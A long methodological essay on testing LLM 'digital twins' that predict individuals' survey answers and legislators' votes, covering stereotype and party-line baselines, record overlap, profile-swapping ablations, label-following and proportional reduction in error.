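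Peng and colleagues also point out that the much higher correlations in the first interview paper were calculated across questions for each person. The revised paper reports both kinds of correlation for five economic games, in which participants decided how much money to keep, share or invest with strangers. Across games, the correlation was 0.56 with labels and 0.45 with the interview and survey answers, so the answers appear to make predictions worse. Across people within each game, the average correlation was 0.04 with labels and 0.11 with the answers, so the answers appear to help slightly. The correlation across games depends mostly on knowing which games lead people to give larger amounts.

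But the score can't explain the whole disagreement, because results still differ widely when every team measures correlation across people. In the German panel, the average correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.51 when the models received the record. For Opus with interviews and survey answers, it was 0.64 on GSS questions with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes/no questions. These two are latent correlations, which estimate the relationship between underlying opinions before people reduce them to a few answer options, so they are higher than ordinary correlations. All four correlations are well above the 0.197 in the 19 new studies.

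Peng and colleagues also tested whether a twin's answers are closer to the person's or to the stereotype produced by the labels-only model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from the stereotype's by 0.132 on average and from the real people's by 0.252. They take this as a sign that the twins rely on demographics. But the test is harsh on twins, because the person's answers contain noise and the stereotype's don't. Suppose a woman's settled views match her group's on 90% of yes/no questions, and she gives her settled answer 85% of the time. A twin that knew all her settled views would agree with the stereotype on 90% of questions and with her on only 85%, so the test would wrongly classify it as a stereotype.

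Opus passed a version of this test anyway. Given interviews and survey answers, it agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with a labels-only prediction (95% interval 1.1 to 6.1). Twins built from participants' short descriptions of themselves clearly failed, agreeing with the labels-only prediction 15.6 points more often than with the person.

### How closely the record covers the questions

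Peng and colleagues objected to the interview study partly because nobody outside the team could tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test. In the revised paper, Park and colleagues address this by using a language model and human checkers to compare all 54,694 pairs of GSS and interview questions. They removed 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated something the interviewer had asked, most of them about facts such as marital status or parents' education. The interview twins scored 69.4% without these questions and 72.4% with them.

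Removing near-duplicates leaves some overlap, because participants can reveal an answer without being asked the question. One participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, from which a model can infer that this person has no supervisor at work. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had Opus label whether the transcript stated or implied the answer to each GSS question. Opus labelled 10.5% of the answers as stated and 41.4% as either stated or implied. The combined share was about 70% for facts and behaviour but only about 25% for political, social and moral attitudes, where 1% to 2% of answers were stated outright.

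On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor implied, the interview twins still scored about 5 points higher than the labels-only prompt. Since their overall lead was 9 points, they must have led by roughly 15 points on the questions the transcript did cover. In the economic games, only 5.5% of cases were classed as giving any basis for inferring the person's choice, and the record didn't improve accuracy. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with labels and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, while predicting the average choice for everybody gave 0.28. How much the record helped the same model therefore depended on how much it revealed about the question.

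Peng and colleagues' 19 studies resemble the games more than the GSS. The record consisted mainly of personality scales, reasoning tests and economic choices, which are little help in predicting whether someone minds an algorithm screening job applicants. The question about lack of control also fits this explanation, because the record included long questionnaires on anxiety, depression and how clearly people understand themselves. These probably helped the model much more with that question than with most of the others.

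In the German panel, by contrast, random selection put closely related questions in both the record and the test. Of the 183 test questions, 22% concerned migration and integration, 16% housing and household services, and 15% employment. Only about seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model given a person's rent, job and country of birth can infer many other facts about her life, but that is weak evidence that it could predict her view of a new law.

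Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that another reason for their larger gains is that household survey questions contain more information about individuals than the personality and reasoning tests in Twin-2K-500. That may also be true, but coverage can explain why the same interviews and survey answers improved GSS predictions and not the accuracy of predictions about the games, while the richness of a record can't.

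The record also helped most on difficult questions. Replacing the labels-only prompt with the full record raised one model's accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions, 6.1 on the middle third and 2.2 on the easiest. But the record seems to have removed a similar share of the error at each level of difficulty, and harder questions had more error to remove. On the easiest third, the model already scored 88.4%, so a gain of 2.2 points removed 19% of the remaining error. The gain across all questions, from 70.6% to 76.2%, also removed 19%. "Difficult" here describes questions on which the model did badly without personal information, which may include some where it misjudged the average German. The larger gains on these questions therefore don't measure how well the model predicts a person's unusual answers.

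How much overlap is acceptable depends on what the developer claims. A personal assistant that repeats what its user has told it is useful, so its test should include questions the record covers. If a developer claims that a twin can answer new questions on a person's behalf, the tester should report the gain separately for answers that are stated in the record, implied by it or not covered by it.

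### Familiar questions and different models

Peng and colleagues also suspect that twins look better on well-known surveys and experiments because the models' training data included the results. They found some evidence of this: their twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new one. But this result concerns average behaviour, and published averages should help a labels-only prompt as much as they help a twin.

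A model's likely familiarity with a test doesn't predict whether the record helped. The dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma are among the most famous experiments in social science, yet the interviews didn't improve predictions of people's choices in them. Researchers need a contract to use the German panel's individual data, but the record raised the correlation there about four times as much as it did in the 19 new studies. Familiarity could still have a subtler effect on the GSS, because a model trained on decades of research on the survey may have learned which opinions tend to go together and could therefore infer more from each answer in a record. Testing this would require new questions on subjects the interviews cover.

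The choice of model explains even less. GPT-4o is older than GPT-4.1, but interviews raised its accuracy on the GSS by 9.4 points. The German study used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 answers, and none clearly did better than ordinary GPT-4.1. Their best result, an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232, came from removing the randomness from GPT-4.1's answers.

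### Better records and newer models

Defenders of digital twins can argue that these results reflect an early technology, and that newer models or better interviews will close the gap with real people. The two versions of the interview study test the claim about newer models, since they applied a 2024 model and a 2026 model to the same people and questions.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
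| Labels only | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Interview's lead over the labels-only prompt | 9.4 points | 9.0 points |
| Interview's lead over the fitted stereotype (62.2%) | 3.4 points | 7.2 points |

The newer model was about four points more accurate both with and without the interview, so it apparently became better at answering surveys in general but not at using what a particular person had said. The fitted stereotype doesn't change with the language model, and the interview's lead over it doubled, so the reply is partly right. But much of that improvement may not be repeatable, because Opus with labels is now within two points of the fitted stereotype. Future models can gain little more by correcting errors about groups, so further progress will have to come mainly from the records.

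More computation didn't improve Opus's score when it used the interviews. In a trial with 64 participants, it scored 72.4% on the full list of GSS questions at both medium and maximum reasoning effort, although it produced about 12 times as much text at maximum effort. It also did no better than GPT-4o in the economic games, where the average error with interviews stayed at about 0.28. Running Opus 5.5 on the 19 new studies, whose data and code are public, would be a stronger test.

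Fine-tuning achieved the highest GSS score, but only by learning from hundreds of other people's answers to the same questions. It can therefore fill gaps in an existing survey, but its score isn't evidence that twins can answer a question nobody has asked. The fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues examined did worse than an ordinary model on studies outside the training data.

Adding survey answers to the interview raised Opus's accuracy by about 3 points, so the two sources contain partly different information. Survey answers also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups, from 7.9 points with labels to 4.5. The interview alone left the gap at 6.9 points, which isn't a statistically clear improvement over labels.

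Collecting more answers has diminishing returns. In the German panel, the last quarter of the record raised average accuracy by about a point and hardly changed the correlation. Questions that divided people more evenly were no more useful in the record than questions chosen at random. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as their full record worked about as well.

The format of the record can matter more than its length. With all 728 answers, one of the German study's models, Ministral 3, scored 65.7% when given a prose summary and 75.5% when given the original questions and answers. With only the 38 labels, Gemma 4 in its reasoning mode scored 64.5% when they were written as prose and 74.8% when they were written as questions and answers. Both prompts therefore have to use the same format. Otherwise, a developer who gives the twin a question-and-answer record but describes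 the labels in prose could report a ten-point gain that comes entirely from the format.

A record's usefulness may depend mostly on whether it covers the right subject. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth collecting to predict how people exercise. They paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, so a broad record makes sense only if it can serve many later questions. Political delegates are a hard case because nobody knows at the time of the interview which bills will come to a vote. In the two-hour interviews, participants stated or implied only 26% of their answers to GSS questions about political attitudes and votes. Peng and colleagues' twins also correlated less strongly with their humans on political subjects than on others.

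## Checking which part of the input produces the gain

A model that beats the stereotype baseline when given a person's record may not have used anything particular to her. Two or three of her answers in the record may nearly repeat the test question, the record may reveal her party or religion, or the model may answer better when its prompt describes any person. A tester can separate these explanations by changing one part of the prompt at a time and scoring the same model on the same people and questions.

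| Change to the prompt | If the score holds up | If the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the record, keep the labels | The record adds nothing to the labels | The record adds something, though not necessarily anything personal |
| Remove the labels, keep the record | The record already supplies what the labels would | The labels add information the model doesn't get from the record |
| Replace the person's profile with another person's | For this score, it doesn't matter whose profile the prompt contains | The model uses what the profile says |
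| Remove answers close to the test question | The rest of the record is enough | The gain depends on answers that nearly settle the question |
| Remove passages that reveal party or religion | The gain doesn't depend on those passages | The record was partly working as a label |

### Labels, record or both

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* tested nine small open models on the votes of 5,775 people on a debating website. Across all subjects, the average score was 50.5% with no information about the person, 56.0% with demographics, 56.5% with her earlier stances and 57.8% with both. (The score is macro F1, which gives "agree" and "disagree" equal weight, so guessing scores about 50%.)

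Demographics gained 5.5 points and earlier stances gained 6.0, but the two together gained only 7.3. One might expect 11.5 if they held entirely different information, so most of the information that helped was in both. The demographics included political and religious ideology, which makes them strong labels. Earlier stances helped more than demographics on subjects such as cars and travel, where people have no party line to follow.

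How much the record improves prediction also depends on whether the predictor has learned from other people's answers. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, GPT-4o and a small Llama model fine-tuned on other participants' answers each predicted the answers of 800 World Values Survey participants.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% |
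| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements of the person's values | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer among all participants | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, demographics | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, 200 statements | 73.5% |
| Most common answer among the participants with the most similar statements | 73.7% |

GPT-4o scored three points higher with 200 statements than with demographics, but still below a predictor that gives everybody the same answer. The fine-tuned model provides better evidence because it had learned the average answers in both conditions and still scored six points higher with the statements. When the answer options kept the survey's finer gradations, GPT-4o's order reversed, with 35.6% for 200 statements and 40.7% for demographics. These models date from 2024, so the figures matter mainly as a warning that the same ablation can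 favour either demographics or statements depending on the answer format.

### Scores that only compare groups

An ablation scored only on group averages provides no information about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, compared three prompts for 1,387 Democrats and Republicans from the Twin-2K-500 panel. One prompt gave only the person's party, another gave nine labels including party and ideology, and the third gave a prose summary of the person's wider profile. Six models answered questions from an earlier study of how warmly each party regards the other, and how warmly each thinks the other regards it.

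Richer prompts didn't reliably bring the models closer to the earlier study's gaps between the parties. GPT-5.4 missed those gaps by an average of 26.1 points with party alone, 26.5 with nine labels and 23.7 with the summary. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average errors were 23.8, 20.5 and 29.2, in the same order. The human gaps were only 24 to 38 points.

The panel members had never answered these questions, so Wang, Hunt and colleagues could score only the differences between parties. Shuffling the predictions within each party wouldn't change those differences, so the comparison can't show whether a summary helps a model tell one Democrat from another.

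The team did measure how well predictions correlated with individual answers within each party for participants in the earlier study, whose answers were available. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.22, but Qwen3.8-27B most closely reproduced the gaps between parties. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) also scored only averages when comparing demographics with personas summarised from past answers. The personas reduced the error on a question about the Supreme Court but slightly increased it on one about living standards.

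### Another person's profile

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) reports the most thorough test of profiles so far. The test used two American surveys: a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, with 1,000 respondents and 63 questions to predict, and the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) module on national identity, with 1,513 respondents and 27 questions.

Every prompt contained eight of the respondent's answers to other questions. Some prompts also contained the respondent's demographic profile, with up to 15 fields. Others contained the profile of either a randomly chosen respondent, a person from census data, or a synthetic persona. The profiles didn't include party or ideology, so the study can't show how models handle the label that matters most in a partisan baseline.

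Eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters assigned a probability to each answer option. For comparison, the team fitted a separate logistic regression for each question to other respondents' answers, using the same eight answers and profile fields as inputs.

The results for the typical open-weight model on the Pew survey were:

| Added to the eight answers | Fall in individual error (Brier score × 100) | Fall in error of overall percentages (points) | Real group differences reproduced |
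|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 22.6% |
| Own profile, 15 fields | 2.56 | 0.74 | 41.8% |
| Own profile, 10 fields | 2.50 | 1.07 | 40.0% |
| Own profile, 4 fields | 1.31 | 0.75 | 31.3% |
| Another respondent's profile, 10 fields | −1.95 | 0.38 | 10.7% |
| Census profile, 10 fields | −1.44 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| Synthetic persona, 4 fields | −1.49 | 0.77 | 18.0% |
| Synthetic persona, 9 fields | −1.16 | −0.53 | 15.5% |

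(The last column counts differences of at least five points between two groups that the human data clearly support.)

A respondent's own profile improved predictions of her answers, while a stranger's made them worse, so the gain for individuals can't come merely from including a description. The full profile lowered individual error by only 3% on the Pew survey and 1% on the ISSP.

These percentages also suggest that the models predicted badly from answers alone. If a fall of about 0.026 is 3% of the error, the Brier score before the fall was probably between 0.7 and 1.0. Giving every option an equal chance scores 0.75 on a four-option question and 0.5 on a two-option one. The typical model seems to have done no better than that, so its small gains are weak evidence of how much a good predictor could learn from a profile.

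By contrast, a census profile improved the overall percentages about as much as the respondent's own profile did. Wang, Shan and Ku conclude that much of the improvement comes from receiving any profile at all. But shuffling the profiles keeps the population's mix of ages, incomes and religions, and census profiles roughly match that mix. The right mix could improve the overall percentages even if every profile were attached to the wrong person.

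Shuffling profiles among respondents can reveal little about overall percentages. In the condition without earlier answers, a person's own profile reduced the error on the Pew survey by 10.24 points, and a random respondent's profile reduced it by 10.21. The two figures could hardly differ, because shuffling gives the model the same set of prompts in a different order. To isolate the effect of having a description, a tester could give everybody the same profile, or one filled with irrelevant details.

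A shuffled control can also exaggerate the value of a person's own profile, because a false profile can increase the model's error. For GPT-6.1 Terra, one of three commercial models the team ran on the Pew survey, a respondent's own ten-field profile reduced individual error by 3.45 (on the scale in the table), while a census profile increased it by 2.54. Only 3.45 of the 5.99 difference between them is therefore a gain from the respondent's own profile, and the rest is error added by the false one. A tester should therefore report the score with no profile alongside the scores with the true and false profiles.

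### What the eight answers added

The appendix of Wang, Shan and Ku varies the number of earlier answers. Seven open-weight models also ran with none, and the typical model reproduced these shares of the real group differences:

| Profile in the prompt | Pew, no answers | Pew, eight answers | ISSP, no answers | ISSP, eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.5% | 0% | 15.8% |
| Own | 40.4% | 41.8% | 33.5% | 34.9% |
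| Another respondent's | 1.2% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 11.8% |

Without answers or a profile, the model receives the same prompt for everybody, so it can't produce any group differences. Giving it eight answers alone raised the share to about 16%. When the model already had the person's profile, adding the eight answers raised the share by only 1.4 points.

This gain is in comparing groups, and it may understate how much the answers help predict individuals. For individual predictions, the appendix reports how much the profile adds at each length of history, and that amount shrinks as the number of answers grows. It gives no figure for the gain from answers alone, so the study is only weak evidence about records, though it is strong evidence about profiles.

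The eight answers contained more information than the models used. Given only those answers, the regression reproduced 41.8% of the Pew differences, compared with 22.6% for the typical model in the full set of eleven. Given the profile as well, the regression reproduced 82.2%. It did better than the models partly because it was fitted to other people's answers to the same questions.

### Label-following

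Digital twins can reproduce a real difference between rich and poor respondents simply because their prompts state each person's income. Wang, Shan and Ku call this label-following, where simulated group differences depend more on the label in the prompt than on the person it describes. Comparing the simulated differences with a real survey won't detect label-following, because the labels in the prompts are correct.

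Their regrouping test breaks the connection between label and person:

1. Give the model each respondent's own eight answers and another respondent's profile.
2. Sort the predictions by the profile shown in the prompt, and count how many real group differences appear.
3. Sort the same predictions by the respondents' actual attributes, and count again.

The typical model's predictions reproduced 36% of the real differences on the Pew survey and 25% on the ISSP when sorted by the profile shown, and 12% on both when sorted by actual attributes. When the team applied the random grouping to predictions made without a profile, those predictions reproduced only about 1% of the differences.

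For example, respondents with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. The typical model's predictions differed by 51 points between prompts showing those two income levels, but the same predictions differed by 2 points when grouped by respondents' actual incomes.

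Any predictor that uses labels will be misled by false ones, so following the labels isn't a fault in itself. The regression followed them too, but it also drew more on the answers. It reproduced 27% of the Pew differences by actual attributes, while the typical language model reproduced 12%. On the ISSP the figures were much closer, at 15% and 12%, so the answers there contained less information that the language models could have used but missed.

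The test matters for twins because when a person departs from her group, her labels and her record predict different answers. If a model usually follows the labels, adding her profile may improve the average score while making the twin worse for her. A tester can't infer the size of this effect from random swaps, because they create stranger combinations than most real people have. The tester can measure it directly by scoring answers that depart from the group and answers that conform to it, with and without the profile in the prompt.

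### Groups that look too alike

Even with correct profiles, the models made groups look more alike than they are. The typical difference between groups in the simulated answers was about a fifth of the real one on both surveys. In the regression's predictions, it was 74% of the real one on the Pew survey and 55% on the ISSP.

On the Pew survey, the typical model reproduced 76% of differences in personal circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in attitudes to government, inequality and the economy. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. Some simulated differences had the wrong sign. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models' simulations, atheists were more likely to say this.

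This seems to contradict the studies that found exaggerated group differences with the stereotyping index and in Pew's synthetic panel. Several differences between the studies could explain much of the conflict.

Wang, Shan and Ku left party and political views out of the profiles. This probably matters, because the largest exaggerations in the earlier studies involved one or the other. But the omission can't be the whole explanation, since Pew's twins also exaggerated the views of Hispanic adults.

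The measures also differ. The stereotyping index compares shares of variance, whereas the new study compares the sizes of gaps, so the same answers can count as exaggerated on the index and flattened on the gap measure. Suppose two equally large groups average 6 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and their members typically differ from the group average by 3 points. Group membership then explains 10% of the variance. If the twins average 5.2 and 4.8 and typically differ from their group's average by only 0.3 points, the gap is a fifth of its real size, but group membership explains 31% of the variance.

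Answer format may explain part of the conflict, because Wang, Shan and Ku averaged probabilities, which avoids the wider gaps that come from taking each person's most likely answer. But the party gaps in *Latent-Predisposition Personas* were too large even without that widening, so answer format can't explain all of the conflict.

The new study counts only questions on which groups actually differ by at least five points, so it leaves out cases in which a model predicts a large difference between groups that barely differ. Those cases were among the worst exaggerations measured with the stereotyping index.

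The models differ greatly. On the Pew survey, the typical simulated difference was 2% as large as the real one for OLMo 3 7B, 64% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 85% for Gemma 4 31B. In each of the five families tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced more real differences. Results from small models may therefore understate how strongly labels affect more capable ones.

Including earlier answers in the prompt explains little of the conflict. Pew's twins had 71 earlier answers and still exaggerated, and the models in the new study reproduced nearly the same share of differences with eight answers as with none. Adding party to these prompts and computing both measures on the same predictions would show how much of the conflict remains. Until then, a tester shouldn't assume that a prompted stereotype errs in a particular direction.

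### Removing answers close to the test question

A few related answers can produce almost the whole gain from a person's record. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) showed this with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The test used OpinionQA, a collection of Pew surveys that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues assembled for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) to compare models' opinions with those of 60 American groups. It covered 15 topics with 100 people each, and each person's record came from the same topic as the answers the model had to predict.

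| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| The three past answers closest to the question | 51% |
| The eight closest answers | 52% |
| Demographics, ideology and up to 16 unselected answers | 51% |
| Demographics, ideology and the eight closest answers | 54% |

Three well-chosen answers did as well as a full profile with up to 16 unselected ones. The gain also varied by topic. On guns, accuracy rose from 51% with the labels alone to 63% with the eight closest answers added. On political views, it rose only from 51% to 52%. The records on guns included answers such as why a person owns a gun, which help a lot in predicting her other answers on guns but little in predicting her views on anything else.

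Answers to similar questions can also mislead the model. Hwang and colleagues describe a Black Democrat who said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" didn't describe them well. The next question asked whether being a supporter of Black Lives Matter described them well. With labels alone, the model correctly predicted that it did, but after seeing the earlier answer it switched to "does not describe me well". It may have copied the earlier answer's wording instead of inferring the person's opinion.

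One way to remove close answers is to filter them by text similarity. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* deleted any earlier stance whose text was too similar to the test statement, as measured with a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. This filter catches paraphrases but leaves related opinions. In the paper's example, the model must predict whether someone thinks a god is needed to explain the universe, and the prompt still includes that person's rejection of the statement "We are the main focus of God".

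For the Pew survey, Wang, Shan and Ku excluded all questions from the same family as the one being predicted, so the input for a question about one federal responsibility never included an answer about another. This stricter rule may help explain why eight answers added so little to the profile.

A tester can combine the two methods by removing near-duplicates, then the same question family, then the whole topic, and recording the gain at each step. Each removal also shortens the record, so the tester should separately remove an equal number of unrelated answers. If the gain falls by the same amount either way, the shorter record is the likely cause. If only the removal of related answers brings the score down to the labels-only level, the twin can extrapolate from a person's answers on a subject but can't predict her answers on a new one.

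### Labels hidden in the record

The model can infer a person's party from her opinions even if every mention of the party is deleted. In its written reasoning for the printed example about God, the model turned the person's stances into a label ("atheism") and based its prediction on that label, although the profile in the same prompt said "agnostic".

Wang, Shan and Ku indirectly measure how well group differences can be reproduced without the group label. They cut the profile from 15 fields to ten, dropping religion among other fields. The share of differences between religious groups that the typical model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%, but the regression still reproduced half of these differences from the remaining fields and the eight answers.

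A tester who edits records should therefore check whether they still reveal party. One way is to train a simple classifier on other people's edited records and measure how often it predicts party correctly. If it is right 85% of the time in a country with two equally large parties, the edited record still works largely as a party label. Further cuts may not help, since removing every sentence that hints at party would remove most of a person's politics, including the opinions that make her unusual.

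Swapping records avoids this problem. Wang, Shan and Ku changed the profile and kept the answers. The tester would instead keep each person's labels and replace their record with that of somebody with the same party, religion, age group and region, so that the replacement reveals the same labels as the original.

Suppose a model scores 62% with only a person's labels, 66% when the record of a matched stranger is added, and 70% when the person's own record is added instead. The first four points can't come from information about the person, because the model had only her labels in both cases. They may come from finer group information that the labels missed, or from the longer prompt. At most, the other four points depend on whose record is used, and some of those may appear only because the stranger's unusual opinions lowered the 66% score. Without the stranger's record as a comparison, a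 developer could attribute all eight points to individual modelling.

The stranger has to match the other person closely on every label that the baseline uses, which requires a large panel. Results also need to be reported separately for questions whose answers are stated in the stranger's record, since a copied fact about her job or marriage will often be wrong for the other person.

### Labels that identify a person

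Fine-tuning creates the opposite problem, in which labels work as a hidden record of the individual. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 people had rated short texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary identity number, or both.

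When the test used new texts but the same raters, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Identity numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the identity numbers gave almost no further improvement. An identity number contains no information about the rater, so the improvement must come from what the model learned about each rater from their earlier ratings in the training data.

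For new raters, neither demographics nor identity numbers meaningfully improved predictions over the text alone. Demographics had helped mainly with raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. For those raters, the attributes worked as an identity number, so the model had learned how each person rated texts and little that applied to other members of their group.

Long profiles make such identification easy. In the 2019 Pew survey, four demographic fields uniquely identified 0.1% of the respondents whom Wang, Shan and Ku used, while all 15 identified about 95%. If a developer fine-tunes a twin and a labels-only model on the same people, the labels-only model may learn to recognise individuals and become too strong a baseline. If only the twin has trained on the people in the test, its gain may come from memorised answers that aren't in the prompt. Testing both models on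 people neither has trained on rules out both errors, but it also excludes the individual knowledge that Orlikowski and colleagues found in the identity numbers. A developer whose product trains on each user also needs to test the same users on new questions, using a baseline that hasn't trained on those users' answers.

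## The party line as the baseline for politicians

Politicians are convenient test subjects for a digital twin because parliaments publish how each member voted in roll-call votes. A long-serving member can have thousands of these votes on record, so a tester doesn't have to recruit a panel. But most members vote with their party most of the time, which makes the partisan baseline much harder to beat than it is among private citizens.

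The party line on a vote is the position that most of a member's party takes, and a vote against it is a defection. Political scientists measure loyalty with party unity scores, the share of votes on which a member sides with her party when most of its members oppose most of the other party's. If members follow the party line 95% of the time, predicting their votes from party alone will be 95% accurate.

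### Ideal points and proportional reduction in error

Political scientists were predicting individual votes long before language models existed. *Congress and Railroad Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1994) uses an ideal-point model, which places each legislator on a map whose main dimension is usually left to right. Each roll call has one point for "yea" and another for "nay", and a legislator votes for the nearer one, apart from random error. A cutting line separates the predicted yeas from the predicted nays. Legislators far from the line are almost certain to vote as predicted, while those close to it are about equally likely to vote either way.

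With only one dimension, a simple procedure finds the positions:

1. Put the legislators in a rough order from left to right.
2. For each roll call, place the cutting line between the two neighbours where it produces the fewest errors.
3. Keep the lines fixed, and move each legislator to the place that produces the fewest errors on her votes.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the number of errors stops falling.

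This procedure classifies about 90% of votes correctly for the 1870s and 1880s. But on a lopsided vote, a predictor can reach 90% by naming the winning side for everybody. Proportional reduction in error (PRE) therefore counts only the errors that a model removes from those of a simple rule:

PRE = (simple rule's errors − model's errors) ÷ simple rule's errors

PRE is a skill score with perfect prediction as the ceiling, so a negative PRE means the model did worse than the rule.

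Poole and Rosenthal's simple rule predicts that every member votes with the chamber's majority, so its errors equal the number of votes on the losing side. When the House of Representatives passed the Interstate Commerce Act by 219 to 41 in 1887, their one-dimensional model classified 84% of the votes correctly, but its proportional reduction in error (PRE) was zero because the simple rule was equally accurate.

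The party-line rule is usually a much stricter baseline than the chamber-majority rule. In May 1886, the Senate voted 32 to 27 on a ban on charging more for a short rail journey than for a longer one on the same route. All 30 Democrats voted on one side and 27 of the 29 Republicans on the other. The chamber-majority rule makes 27 errors, and the ideal-point model's PRE of 0.89 means it made three. The party-line rule makes two, so the model's PRE over the party line is (2 − 3)/2, or −0.50.

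Ideal points are more useful when a party splits. On an 1874 railroad bill, 44 Republicans and five Democrats broke with their parties, so predicting that everyone would follow the party line gives 49 errors. The ideal-point model made 44 errors, a proportional reduction in error (PRE) of 10% relative to the party line.

An ideal-point model learns from each member's own votes, so it isn't a stereotype baseline. It is still worth including in a test, because a twin that beats the party line but loses to an ideal-point model may have learned only that a member is on the moderate or extreme wing of her party. But the standard model can't forecast votes, because it needs other members' votes on a bill to place the cutting line.

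### A legislator with 1,000 votes

Take an invented legislator who has cast 1,000 votes, 950 of them with her party.

| Predictor | Right on 950 loyal votes | Right on 50 defections | Accuracy | PRE over the party line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party line | 950 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Model | 940 | 15 | 95.5% | 10% |

Across a legislator's 1,000 votes, predicting that she follows the party line gives 50 errors and the model makes 45, so the model's proportional reduction in error (PRE) is (50 − 45)/50, or 10%. If she is in opposition and the chamber majority votes her way only 600 times, the chamber-majority rule gives 400 errors, and the model's PRE against that rule is (400 − 45)/400, or 89%. A developer could truthfully report 95.5% accuracy, a PRE of 89% or a PRE of 10%, but only the last shows how much the model improved on her party label.

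When every vote is either for or against, PRE over the party line can also be written as:

PRE = (defections predicted correctly − loyal votes predicted as defections) ÷ all defections

A model improves on the party line only if more than half of the defections it predicts are real. The model here predicted 25 defections, of which 15 were real and 10 were not, so it removes (15 − 10)/50, or 10%, of the party line's errors. A fair coin flipped 25 times would land heads at least 15 times about a fifth of the time. Even 1,000 votes from one loyal legislator are therefore weak evidence, so a test should include members who defect often.

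### The European Parliament

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four open models vote as 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 proposals from 2024, for a total of 27,770 votes. Each prompt gave the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (a larger group in which national parties sit together). It also included the speeches in which each group's representative had explained the group's position, in random order and without the names of politicians, parties or groups. The model answered "for", "against" or "abstention".

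The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B when it wrote out its reasoning first, with a weighted F1 of 0.793. Predicting "for" every time scores 0.666, since about 77% of the real votes were "for". For each of the three possible answers, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that answer that are right with the share of real cases of it that the model finds. Weighted F1 averages the three scores according to how common each answer is.

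That comparison uses the weaker rule, which gives all members the same prediction. Kreutner and colleagues' appendix includes a baseline closer to the party line. BERT, a small language model, classified each group representative's speech as positive or negative, and the baseline assigned the matching vote to the whole group. This baseline used each speaker's group membership, which was not given to Llama.

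| Group | Llama 3.1 70B | Group line guessed from the speech | Always "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.521 |
| Greens | 0.867 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Renew (liberals) | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.901 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.823 | 0.762 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.536 | 0.283 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.454 | 0.135 |
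| Members without a group | 0.596 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| Everyone | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.666 |

Llama's lead over the guessed group line is 0.031, about a quarter of its lead over the majority vote, and it varies widely between groups. Among the Greens and the three large centrist groups, Llama was between 0.019 worse and 0.021 better than the guessed line. It made clear gains on the left and right edges and among members without a group, for whom the baseline had no speech to use and predicted "for". This pattern suggests that Llama's advantage came mainly from forecasting party positions better, since its prompt named each member's national party and the baseline used only the member's group.

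Llama's errors fit that reading. The majority vote it predicted for a group matched the group's real majority vote in 86% of cases, and in 90% of the cases where the real majority didn't abstain. For centrist groups, it usually predicted the group line correctly but missed the members who broke with it, while for groups at the edges of the political spectrum, it often got the line itself wrong.

Kreutner and colleagues also report that simulated members varied within their groups almost as much as real ones did (a median variance of 0.08 compared with 0.10). The model therefore didn't give every member of a group the same vote, but these figures don't show whether it correctly predicted which members would dissent.

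In an ablation with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt always contained the member's name:

| Prompt | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and country | 0.684 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name and all attributes | 0.728 |

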